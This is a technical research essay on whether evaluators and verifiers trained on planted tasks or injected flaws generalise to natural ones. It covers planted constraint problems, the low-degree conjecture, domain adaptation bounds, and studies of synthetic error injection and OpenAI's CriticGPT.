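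Balanced planting at those densities is therefore hard for particular solvers, but the theorem does not prove that it is undetectable. Above 4.27 clauses per variable, an exhaustive search for a solution would reveal the planting.

### Pairs of instance and solution

Someone who plants a task keeps the hidden solution as its label, so the pair of instance and solution matters as well as the instance. Even if planted instances were indistinguishable from random ones, the hidden solutions could be unusual among all solutions of those instances. A program that learned from them what correct solutions look like would learn their unusual features too. The theorem on instances does not rule this out.

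In a corollary, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues prove that, below the condensation threshold, a planted instance paired with its hidden solution is contiguous with a random instance paired with one of its solutions drawn at random. This means that if a property fails for a vanishing share of planted pairs, it also fails for a vanishing share of the natural pairs. This is closer to what a developer wants from planted labels, because a verifier judges a proposed solution together with its task.

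The corollary holds because, in problems such as colouring, planting is nearly equally likely to produce a given graph from any of its balanced colourings (those that use each colour about equally often). Given the graph, the hidden colouring is therefore close to a random draw from all those colourings.

In balanced 3-SAT, by contrast, the probability that a particular solution was the hidden one, given the finished formula, is proportional to q raised to the number of literals it makes true. Planting therefore favours solutions that only just satisfy their clauses. The hidden solution makes about half the literals true, while a solution drawn uniformly from the same formula would make more of them true on average. The corollary still applies, but only if the natural solution is drawn with the same weights, and solutions to ordinary formulas do not arise that way.

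At low enough density, balanced planting hides an unusual solution in a typical formula. Uniform planting produces an unusual formula, though the hidden assignment is a fair draw from that formula's solutions.

Even for colouring, the corollary describes solutions drawn at random from all solutions, which is not how solvers find them. At high enough degrees, typical colourings lie in frozen clusters, where a fixed share of the vertices can take only one colour. Krzakala and Zdeborová knew of no algorithm that finds such colourings in polynomial time. The colourings that solvers find in this range are therefore unlike both typical and planted ones.

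### Tests that run in reasonable time

Contiguity excludes every possible test, including those too slow to run in practice. For most planted tasks it is enough that no efficient test works, but this is much harder to prove. Most of the evidence comes from the low-degree method, in which researchers analyze one simple family of tests as a stand-in for all efficient ones.

The tests in this family are polynomials in the entries of an instance, where an entry records, for example, whether a particular edge is present. Counting edges is a polynomial of degree 1. Counting triangles has degree 3, because a triangle needs three edges at once. For a planted distribution P and a null distribution Q, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, define the degree-D advantage as

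Adv(D) = max over f of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f],

where f ranges over polynomials of degree at most D. This is the largest shift that planting causes in any such statistic, measured in the statistic's standard deviations on random instances. The matching-signs test for uniform 3-SAT has degree 2 and shifts by 5.7 standard deviations in the example with 1,000 variables. At a fixed density the shift grows with the square root of n. The triangle count in the three-colour example shifts by about 0.53 standard deviations at any size.

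Samuel Hopkins proposed the low-degree conjecture in 2018. It applies when the null model has independent entries and relabelling the vertices leaves the planted model unchanged. In its polynomial-time form, the conjecture is that if polynomials whose degree grows slightly faster than log n have only bounded advantage in distinguishing the two models, no polynomial-time test can be almost always right once a small fixed share of the entries has been replaced with random values.

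### Algorithmic contiguity and its direction

A test may be useful without being almost always right, as the triangle count shows. Li (2025), in *Algorithmic contiguity from low-degree conjecture and applications in correlated random graphs*, therefore introduced a version of contiguity for efficient tests. P is algorithmically contiguous with respect to Q if no efficient test can flag at least a constant share of instances from P while almost never flagging instances from Q. Li proves that, under the low-degree conjecture, a bounded advantage implies this property.

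The proof turns a test for single instances into a test for bundles. Each bundle contains either only random instances, or random instances with one planted instance at an unknown position. If a test almost never flags random instances, it can be run on every member of a bundle, and any flag would suggest that the bundle contains a planted instance. But the random instances dilute the planted one, and in a large enough bundle the low-degree advantage tends to zero. Under the conjecture, no efficient test for bundles then does better than guessing, so the test for single instances cannot exist.

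*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) extends the result to advantages that grow. If the squared advantage is at most Δ, no efficient test can flag a constant share of planted instances while keeping its false-alarm rate far below 1/Δ. This holds only if the degree D is large enough relative to Δ and the test's running time. With Δ = 1,000, the result does not rule out a test that wrongly flags one random instance in a hundred. Li presents the results as conditional evidence because the argument also applies the conjecture to the bundles, which are less symmetric than the conjecture originally required.

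If an efficiently checkable event is rare on random instances, it is also rare on planted ones. A bounded advantage does not guarantee the converse, that any event rare on planted instances is also rare on random ones.

Suppose a generator produces random instances and discards the half that have some easily checked feature. No event is more than twice as likely under this generator as under the null model, and the advantage is at most 1 at every degree, so the condition in Li's theorem holds. A program could still be right on everything the generator produces and wrong on half of the instances the generator discards. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy on planted tasks carries over to natural ones, which is what a developer who trains on planted tasks needs.

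One way to get that direction is to bound the advantage with the two distributions swapped, which requires calculating variances under the planted model. Li notes that researchers usually use the null model as the reference because it makes the calculation easier. Another way is to show that the advantage tends to zero. Under a stronger form of the conjecture, no efficient test then beats guessing, so every efficient test must flag planted and random instances at nearly the same rate, and the guarantee holds in both directions. Neither method covers pairs of instance and solution, so neither replaces the corollary for colouring.

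### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

The conjecture's conditions were included to exclude known exceptions. The noise condition, for example, rules out Gaussian elimination. But the conjecture is now known to be false as stated. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) shows that one version fails because of the kind of noise it uses, and suggests a repair. The paper also gives an example showing that the symmetry condition is necessary.

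Buhai and colleagues then refuted a broader version of the conjecture, which ties higher degrees to longer running times, with a counterexample that meets all its conditions. They built symmetric random graphs on which polynomials have no advantage up to a degree close to n. Under the conjecture, detection should take nearly exponential time, but an algorithm based on error-correcting codes needs only about n^(log n) steps. That is still more than polynomial time, so the version that matters most in practice remained open.

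*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproves the conjecture with a planted graph. Each vertex has a hidden vector, and an algebraic rule applied to two vectors decides whether an edge joins their vertices. Any small set of edges looks exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomial tests have zero advantage up to degrees well above log n. A different test detects the planting in time proportional to the size of the input. It takes a small block of the adjacency matrix, enlarges it with products of its entries and computes its rank. The rank is full for a random graph and lower for a planted one, even after noise has replaced a small constant share of the edges.

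These examples rely on deliberately built-in algebraic structure, and few natural problems contain anything like it. But in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) found that the method also fails on a well-studied statistical problem, for which they give a simple polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates noise. The problem's null model lacks the independent entries that Hopkins required, so the result does not refute the original conjecture, but it weakens the case for trusting the method outside its stated conditions.

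Constraint problems have produced exceptions too. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) describes noisy k-XOR instances that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, although low-degree predictions suggest exponential difficulty. The construction lacks the required symmetry, so it does not overturn the n^(r/2) conjecture about random instances. In *Gibbs Sampling in the Shattered Phase by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, Zhou, Shutty and colleagues (2026) studied a related task on random k-XOR instances, drawing assignments at random while favoring those that satisfy more constraints. They proved that low-degree polynomials and all other "stable" algorithms, whose output changes little when one constraint changes, fail over a range of settings. Prange's algorithm, an older method from cryptanalysis, succeeds in part of that range.

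The lower bounds for polynomials are still theorems. If the advantage is bounded, no polynomial of the stated degree reliably separates planted from random instances, and this covers most tests based on counting small patterns. Researchers still use the method as a guide to what other algorithms can do. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) cites the refutations but still treats low-degree failure as "convincing evidence" of hardness for many natural problems. Mao also points to a positive result by Hsieh and colleagues, which shows that no test of any kind works once noise is added if the planted distribution stays the same under every reordering of the entries and the advantage tends to zero up to a high enough degree.

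A low-degree bound is therefore reasonable evidence for a generator that makes simple, independent random choices, but weaker evidence for one that computes its tasks by an algebraic rule, since a rank calculation might expose the rule. For planted colourings below the condensation threshold, the conjecture is unnecessary because contiguity has been proved against every test.

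## Does indistinguishability imply that an evaluator transfers?

Suppose an evaluator is accurate on planted tasks, and no test can tell those tasks from natural ones. Whether the evaluator must also be accurate on the natural tasks depends on what information the tests use. The argument for transfer is that extra mistakes on natural tasks would reveal which tasks were natural. If this argument worked, quiet planting would do much to relieve the shortage of labels. The results on planted constraint problems concern instances, not trained evaluators, so the derivations below that name no author are new applications of standard facts.

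### Tests that use the labels

As before, P and Q are the distributions of planted and natural pairs of task and label. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Suppose this distance is at most ε, and let E be the event that the evaluator's verdict differs from the correct label. The evaluator's error rate is P(E) on planted tasks and Q(E) on natural ones. Since E is one of the events that the distance covers,

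|Q(E) − P(E)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.02, an evaluator that errs on 3% of planted tasks errs on between 1% and 5% of natural ones.

The inequality still holds under the weaker premise that no efficient test separates the pairs by more than ε, provided the evaluator is itself efficient. Running the evaluator and comparing its verdict with the label is then an efficient test, so the premise applies to it.

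The argument is therefore valid for input-label pairs. But developers can't check its premise without labels for natural tasks, and most theory about planting compares only inputs. If the two input distributions are within ε in total variation and one rule f gives the correct label for both kinds of task, the distributions of pairs are also within ε, because any event about (x, f(x)) is an event about x.

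Indistinguishability can fail to imply transfer in two ways. Planted and natural tasks may follow different rules, as when a simulated user and a real person make the same choices for different reasons. Or the rule may be the same but too hard to compute, so no efficient test can check whether a verdict is wrong.

### Solvers and evaluators

If an efficient solver's answers can be checked quickly, running the solver and then the check is itself an efficient test. A solver that succeeded on 90% of planted formulas and 20% of random ones would separate the two by 70 percentage points. So if no efficient test separates them by more than one point, every efficient solver's success rates on the two must be within one point of each other. The test needs only the task, not the hidden solution, because any valid solution counts.

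An evaluator may instead have to decide whether a formula has a solution. Nobody has a quick way to check a "no" verdict, so an efficient test cannot measure the evaluator's error rate. Indistinguishable inputs guarantee only that the evaluator outputs "yes" about equally often on planted and random formulas. If it outputs "yes" for 99% of planted formulas and efficient tests separate the inputs by at most one percentage point, it outputs "yes" for at least 98% of random ones. All of those verdicts are wrong if the random formulas have no solutions.

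*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* describes a planting that fits this case. Each clause has four literals, and the probability of each true/false pattern depends on how many literals the hidden assignment makes true: 3/32 for one, 1/16 for two, 1/32 for three, 1/8 for four and zero for none. Every clause therefore has at least one true literal, so the hidden assignment solves every formula. Each literal is true half the time, and any two literals agree half the time. If true counts as +1 and false as −1, only products of three literals have a nonzero average, which is 1/4. The distribution complexity is therefore 3, and the known polynomial-time methods need about n^(3/2) clauses.

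Take a million variables and 12 million clauses. Ignoring constant factors, detection would need about a billion clauses. In a random formula of this size, a given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 15/16, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n · (15/16)^(12n) ≈ e^(−0.081n),

or about e^(−81,000). Always answering "yes" is right on every planted formula and wrong on practically every random one, though no known efficient method can tell which is which.

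Adding random formulas, correctly labelled "no", to the training set would not help, because an efficient evaluator that got both kinds right could distinguish planted formulas from random ones. The same work uses this reasoning to show that distinguishing planted from random formulas is a special case of refutation, and therefore that statistical algorithms cannot refute random formulas that have too few clauses.

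Formulas that are only nearly satisfiable give a similar example. Distribution complexity can equal the clause length only for parity constraints, which Gaussian elimination solves when there is no noise. Suppose each clause has three literals and the hidden assignment violates 5% of the parity constraints. A clause is unsatisfied only when all its literals are false, which is one of the four patterns that violate parity, so the hidden assignment leaves about 1.25% of clauses unsatisfied. In random formulas with more than about ten clauses per variable, every assignment almost certainly leaves over 2% unsatisfied. An evaluator asked whether some assignment can satisfy 98% of the clauses faces the same problem as before.

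These examples depend on limits to computation. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues show that the condensation threshold never lies above the satisfiability threshold. So wherever they prove contiguity, nearly all random instances have solutions, and "yes" is the correct answer for both planted and random instances. The two kinds can differ in satisfiability and still be hard to tell apart only if the planting can be detected by slow tests but not by fast ones.

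Indistinguishability can guarantee more for an evaluator that judges a proposed solution. Anyone can check an assignment by substituting it into a formula, so if planted formulas and proposed assignments together are indistinguishable from natural ones, the evaluator's error rate carries over. But a developer with such a check has little need for a trained evaluator, and the guarantee is missing for tasks whose verdicts nobody can check quickly, which is where developers most want it.

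### Five per cent error under contiguity

Contiguity is weaker than a small total variation distance, because it concerns only events whose probability tends to zero. If the evaluator's error rate on planted pairs tends to zero as the tasks grow, and the natural distribution is contiguous with respect to the planted one, then the error rate on natural pairs also tends to zero. If the error rate on planted pairs stays at 5%, contiguity puts no useful limit on the error rate on natural pairs.

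For example, suppose natural tasks are evenly split between types A and B, while 95% of the planted tasks a generator produces are type A. Apart from these proportions, the two distributions are identical. They are mutually contiguous, since any event that is vanishingly rare under one is also vanishingly rare under the other. An evaluator that is always right on A and always wrong on B has an error rate of 5% on planted tasks and 50% on natural ones.

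Type B is ten times as common among natural tasks as among planted ones. In general, if no event is more than K times as likely among natural tasks, the natural error rate is at most K times the planted one. When K is very large or unknown, an average can replace it. Let L be the natural probability of a pair divided by its planted probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Q(E) ≤ √(E_P[L²] · P(E)).

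In the example, E_P[L²] is about 5.26, so the bound on natural error is 51%, close to the true 50%. The bound guarantees a natural error rate below 5% only if the planted error rate is below about 0.05%.

### Planted flaws need three comparisons

When flaws are planted, altered work should be distinguishable from unaltered work. If half of a training set is flawed and half is clean, an evaluator with accuracy a must flag flawed examples at a rate 2a − 1 higher than clean ones. At 90% accuracy, the difference is 80 percentage points. Successful training therefore proves that the two halves differ, but the evaluator may be responding to differences other than the flaws.

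Answering that takes separate comparisons, because an edit can change more than correctness.

| Comparison | Desired result | Possible meaning of the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and clean work | Distinguishable | The edits did no damage, or the evaluator cannot recognise it |
| Planted and natural flaws | Indistinguishable | The evaluator may find planted flaws and miss natural ones |
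| Harmlessly edited and untouched work | Indistinguishable | Editing leaves a trace that the evaluator can use in place of the flaw |

Suppose a loop adds up entries 0 to 9 of a list and runs while "i < 10". Changing the condition to "i <= 10" plants a flaw, while changing it to "i <= 9" leaves the loop's behavior the same. If the training set contains only untouched functions and functions with the planted flaw, an evaluator could get a perfect score by flagging every "<=". It would then flag the harmless edit and miss a natural mistake such as starting the total at 1.

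A trace of planting shows only that a shortcut is available, and it does no damage if the evaluator ignores it. The absence of a trace doesn't guarantee transfer, because someone could insert bugs without detectable signs of editing but choose kinds that programmers seldom write.

The inequality for pairs applies to each class separately. Recall on natural flaws differs from recall on planted flaws by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of flawed work. The false-alarm rate changes by at most the total variation distance between the clean work used in training and the clean work the evaluator is applied to in deployment.

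Even if an evaluator's detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same on natural work, its flags can become less reliable. Suppose it finds 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 4% of clean work. On a balanced training set, about 96% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of natural work is flawed, only about 54% of its flags there are correct, because most of the work is clean.

### The domain adaptation bound

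*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) studies when a classifier trained on one source of data works on another. For example, a spam filter trained on some people's email may have to work for a new user. The paper's first bound has the same terms as the argument above. Target error is at most source error, plus a distance between the inputs, plus the average difference between the two labelling rules. Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling difference to be small in practice, which is reasonable for spam if users mostly agree on what spam is, but is one of the things in doubt for planted tasks.

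The distance in that bound covers every possible event, and finite samples can't estimate it for arbitrary distributions. Ben-David and colleagues therefore restrict attention to a class H of classifiers the learner might choose. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main bound for any evaluator h in H is

natural error(h) ≤ planted error(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

Here d(P, Q) is twice the largest change, from planted to natural inputs, in the rate at which any two evaluators in H disagree. The term λ is the lowest sum of planted and natural error that a single evaluator in H can achieve.

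The proof compares h with h*, the evaluator that achieves λ. On natural tasks, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½·d higher than on planted tasks, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

**Planted error.** Developers can measure this directly, and training reduces it.

Divergence is the part of the bound that indistinguishability addresses. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate it by training a classifier to separate the two sets of unlabelled inputs. With equal numbers of each, a best accuracy of 50% means no divergence, 60% adds 0.2 to the bound, and 90% adds 0.8. Finding the best classifier is intractable for most useful classes of classifier, so failure to separate the inputs may only mean that the classifier was too weak.

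If the joint error λ is large, no evaluator in the class does well on both planted and natural tasks, however similar the inputs look. Estimating λ requires labels for the natural tasks.

In the satisfiability example, an efficient evaluator is wrong whenever it outputs "no" for a planted formula or "yes" for a random one. If efficient tests separate the formulas by at most ε, these two error rates add up to at least 1 − ε, so λ is nearly 1. The bound then allows total failure even though planted error and divergence can both be near zero. If H also includes an evaluator that searches exhaustively for solutions, λ falls to zero, but that evaluator separates planted from random formulas perfectly, so ½·d rises to 1 and the bound still allows total failure.

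For a large model, the bound helps identify what can go wrong but rarely guarantees that an evaluator will transfer well. Its sampling term grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a class of models can produce. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples of each kind, the sampling term alone is about 0.68.

The bound can also be too pessimistic when flaws are more common in one set of tasks than the other. If 50% of planted tasks and 5% of natural ones are flawed, the pooled inputs differ even if planted flaws look exactly like natural ones. An evaluator that recognises flaws perfectly would flag 50% of one set and 5% of the other. This difference can add 0.45 to the bound even though the evaluator makes no mistakes. Comparing planted with natural tasks separately for flawed and clean work avoids this problem.

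### Testing natural inputs before accepting a verdict

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) replaces the hard-to-compute divergence with a test. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the distribution where the classifier will be used. A developer with labelled planted tasks and unlabelled natural ones has the same kinds of data. The learner either rejects the new data or accepts it and returns a classifier that must, with high probability, have low error on that data. If the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, the learner must usually accept, so it can't avoid mistakes by rejecting everything.

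One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input features. If all the moments up to a certain degree are close, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works when one low-degree polynomial is never above the correct labelling rule, another is never below it, and the average squared gap between the two is small on the training distribution. The gap is then also small on any data with matching moments, and the fitted polynomial stays close to the rule.

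A version of the transfer argument works even if inputs match only on a limited set of tests, provided the labelling rule is simple enough for those tests to constrain it. The planted-formula counterexample lacks this guarantee, because satisfiability is much harder than any property the tests can measure.

Simplicity matters even when one rule labels all the data perfectly. Klivans and colleagues prove a lower bound for monotone functions, where switching an input on never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". For d binary inputs and sufficiently large d, their kind of learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when training inputs are uniformly random. At d = 1,000, that is about a trillion examples. For large d, ordinary learning of these functions, where the distribution doesn't change, takes far less time.

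Klivans and colleagues also prove that no such learner can remove the dependence on λ. Suppose natural inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, but every natural label is reversed. The learner sees the same data as it would if the labels agreed, so it must usually accept, and a classifier that is right in one case is wrong in the other. They call this construction contrived, but a milder version is easier to imagine. Suppose a simulated user and a real person want different things in 10% of otherwise identical cases. An evaluator that perfectly predicts the simulated user is then wrong about the person in those cases, and no test on inputs can find them.

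Later work extends the method to models that return numbers, as many reward models do. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer when the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further regularity condition. For a broader class of networks, the exponent in the running time roughly doubles with each extra layer. The guarantee still includes λ, so a test on inputs cannot rule out a change in what counts as a good score.

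A learner can also abstain on individual tasks, which is useful if only some natural tasks are unlike the planted ones. In this setting, called PQ learning, the learner may reject only a small share η of the training distribution, so it can't abstain everywhere. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) find and reject regions that hold much more natural than planted data. They show that the two distributions don't have to match. If certain averages on natural inputs are at most R times those on planted ones, the natural error is at most about R times the sum of λ and the planted error. The bound R resembles the factor K above, but an efficient algorithm can enforce it.

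The error bound for abstention weakens when the labels conflict. Part of the bound divides errors on the training distribution by η. If the best joint classifier errs on 1% of planted tasks, no classifier in the class does better there, and η is 5%, that part alone is 40%.

Checking tasks one at a time can be no harder than checking the whole set. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the two problems are computationally equivalent when the learner can assume nothing about the training distribution. If a learner rejects a set of m examples, it has detected a difference between the training and test distributions, which gives a test on single examples with an advantage of about 1/m. Their algorithm combines many of these weak tests into a strong one.

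The equivalence also means that either task is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for halfspaces, which classify points by the side of a flat boundary they fall on. More generally, according to *Learning When to Stop (2026)*, a guarantee against arbitrary shifts must assume some structure or let the learner abstain.

The hardness for halfspaces disappears if the learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses during training. Planting is weaker than this, because a developer can choose a label and build a task to fit it but may have no way to label a task that someone else supplies.

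### Learning the right rule despite detectable inputs

An evaluator can transfer even when planted tasks are easy to recognise. A program that checks an assignment against every clause of a formula is just as accurate on uniformly planted formulas as on random ones. It doesn't use the four-sevenths bias that makes the planted formulas recognisable.

Whether training produces such a program depends on which other programs fit the training data. Suppose the training set contains planted formulas like the earlier one, with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses, each paired with either the hidden assignment, labelled "correct", or a random one, labelled "incorrect". The hidden assignment makes about 7,200 of the 12,600 literals true. A random one makes about 6,300 true, with a standard deviation of about 63. An evaluator could therefore accept any assignment that makes more than 6,750 literals true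 and almost never make a mistake in training.

Natural candidates differ from the random assignments in the training set because a solver may get stuck on an assignment that satisfies all but one clause. Such an assignment has about as many true literals as a real solution, so the counting rule accepts it, while the substitution rule rejects it. Accuracy on the training set gives no reason to prefer either rule, because the random assignments violate about 525 clauses each and almost never come this close to satisfying every clause.

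In their 2023 work on testable learning, Klivans and colleagues describe this problem using a disagreement region, the set of all inputs on which two rules can disagree even though both nearly match the true rule on the training distribution. Suppose the learner can represent a single rule that correctly labels both planted and natural tasks, and few natural tasks fall in this region. Then any rule that fits the planted tasks closely enough will transfer, even if the inputs look different in other respects. In the example, near misses fall in the region, so an evaluator has no such guarantee if many of the natural tasks are near misses.

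The region where labels remain uncertain can be large even for simple rules. If a halfspace's boundary passes through the centre of the data, training examples on both sides determine its direction, and only points near the boundary remain uncertain. If the boundary is so far out that every training example has the same label, its direction remains unknown, and many distant points could fall on either side. A set of planted tasks with too little variety in its labels or flaws can leave an evaluator's behaviour on natural tasks just as uncertain.

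An evaluator may still learn the right rule when the region is large, because training may favour that rule over the shortcuts. Testing the evaluator on labelled cases where the right rule and the shortcuts disagree can show whether this happened. Its accuracy on more tasks from the same generator can't show this, because the rules give nearly the same answers on those tasks.

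## Verifiers trained on inserted errors

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* is the most controlled test of whether training on planted flaws carries over to natural ones. David Wu, Shreyas Kapur, Anant Sahai and Stuart Russell tried to teach small language models to notice and repair their own mistakes. Each model solved problems in written steps and also acted as the verifier, which meant it had to stop when a step was wrong.

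The idea comes from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on perfect driving has no examples of how to recover when it drifts towards the edge of the lane. To provide them, one team artificially shifted the camera's position during training and taught the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues tried the same approach with artificial mistakes in reasoning.

### Training small models to catch their own mistakes

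The researchers used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2). The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and filling in a 4×4 Sudoku grid by repeatedly finding an empty cell where only one digit fits.

For each model and task, one version trained on correct worked solutions alone, and another trained on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each injection placed a wrong version of a step, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake", before the correct step. For example, a line adding 9,872 and 86,380 might give 106,252, a carrying mistake, followed by those words and the correct total of 96,252. The training loss excluded the wrong line, so the model was trained to spot and fix the error but not to make it.

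The researchers based the injected errors on real mistakes that two models had made in multiplication, which they read and sorted into types. Half of the errors they injected into additions were carrying mistakes, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a random number. They set the frequencies by trial and error, keeping those that gave the best final accuracy on a separate model.

To check how well the injected errors matched natural ones, they collected 100 incorrect multiplication attempts by a model trained only on correct solutions. They cut each attempt off just before the first wrong step and drew 10,000 wrong versions of that step from the injector. The model's exact mistake appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. For 70% of Qwen2.5's mistakes and 30% of gemma-3's, the injector had more than a 15% chance of producing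 the same wrong step on a single draw.

The researchers then gave each model partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether its next step flagged the error and the step after that was correct. Some of the errors came from the injector, and the natural ones came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of injected errors but 20% of natural ones. The smallest drop was for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, from 100% of injected errors to 78% of natural ones. Even there, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Neither sampling the models' answers more randomly nor giving the corrections more weight in training made much difference.

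The training also did little to improve final-answer accuracy, which rose by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but did not improve for gemma-3.

### Why coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct synthetic errors but not the context-dependent errors they make themselves. Their coverage figures show that the injector could produce a model's mistake at the step where the model made it. But in training, errors appeared at random steps, most of which a good solver gets right.

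A rough estimate from the published numbers suggests that the injected errors rarely matched mistakes Qwen2.5 would have made itself. The version trained on correct solutions solved 92% of the multiplication problems. Each solution has seven steps, so if mistakes are independent, the model errs on about 1.2% of steps. If the injector reproduces the exact mistake 15% of the time at those steps, about 0.18% of injected errors are ones the model would have made.

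For nearly all the rest, the model can succeed by computing the step itself and flagging any difference from the written one. This shortcut fails on the model's own mistakes, because recomputing the step tends to give the same wrong answer. The models' failures fit this explanation, because after flagging a mistake of their own, they often repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn one mechanism for computing a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change its answer.

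Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2 solved only 2% of the multiplication problems and must have made mistakes often. Difficulty probably matters too, since natural errors cluster at steps a model can't do, while injected errors also land on steps it usually gets right. Inserting a different wrong value at the steps where the model fails would help separate these effects, but the study reports no such test.

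The researchers considered another explanation, that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because its moves are easier to check than to find, and recognition still fell from 94% to 8%. However, they did not measure coverage for Sudoku, so this drop can't be compared with a known degree of overlap. They also counted a digit as an error if other digits were still possible in that cell, even if the digit later turned out to be right. Some of the natural "errors" may therefore have been lucky guesses.

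The models were also far smaller than those developers normally use as evaluators, and a larger model might learn a general checking procedure from the same data. The study shows that this form of injection failed, but it doesn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own mistakes, so it doesn't show how much better that alternative would have done.

### OpenAI's code critics

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had more success with critics trained on bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. Contractors ranked several critiques of each altered program, including one made from their own descriptions of the bugs. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train a GPT-4-based critic called CriticGPT.

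In code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than paid human reviewers did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. In code with natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Human reviewers wrote more complete critiques of the code with natural bugs, which people had already caught once, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT was worse at finding those bugs.

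Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT gives clearer evidence of a transfer problem. CriticGPT's advantage was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had also received more training. CriticGPT found more natural bugs and raised fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

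A search procedure recovered some of the missing coverage. It generated 28 critiques of each answer, forcing the model to keep quoting new passages to comment on, and chose among them using the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for length. This improved results on both inserted and natural bugs, though longer critiques also contained more invented problems.

The best evidence for planting errors is that critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect this happened because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to. If so, inserted bugs helped mainly by making the training labels more reliable, and that benefit could outweigh the mismatch with natural errors.

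The critic also found naturally occurring faults that people had missed outside its training material. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first.

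In a harder task, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had to pick the correct one. Comments from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find problems that were hard enough, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Even in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

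### Bugs that small edits rarely produce

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, in mutation testing. They make small changes to a working program, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and check whether its test suite detects them. The result applies to real faults only if the changes resemble those faults. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, point out that making realistic changes depends on knowing precisely what faults the code tends to contain.

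Tambon and colleagues examined 333 faulty Python functions written by three early code models and sorted the bugs into ten patterns. Some patterns, such as a missing check for an unusual input, are easy to imitate with a small edit, but others are not. For example, Codex, one of the models, had to write a function that returned a program's command-line flags as a string. The function sorted the flags alphabetically, which nobody had asked for and which made the answer wrong. Tambon and colleagues remark that a human developer would rarely add such a feature.

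Another of their patterns is code based on a misreading of the request. The code may be sound but solve the wrong problem, so no single line is faulty. To plant such a bug, someone would have to write a good solution to a slightly different task. An evaluator trained on local edits may learn to look for lines that clash with the surrounding code, and it may miss this kind of bug because a well-written solution to the wrong task has no such lines.

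The three models are now old, and newer ones probably make these mistakes in different proportions. A set of planted bugs can therefore go out of date even if it was accurate at first.

### Errors in formal mathematical statements

Mistranslation is also the main concern in autoformalization, the task of turning a mathematical problem written in ordinary language into a formal statement for a proof assistant such as Lean. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a statement that compiles and looks right may not mean the same thing as the original problem.

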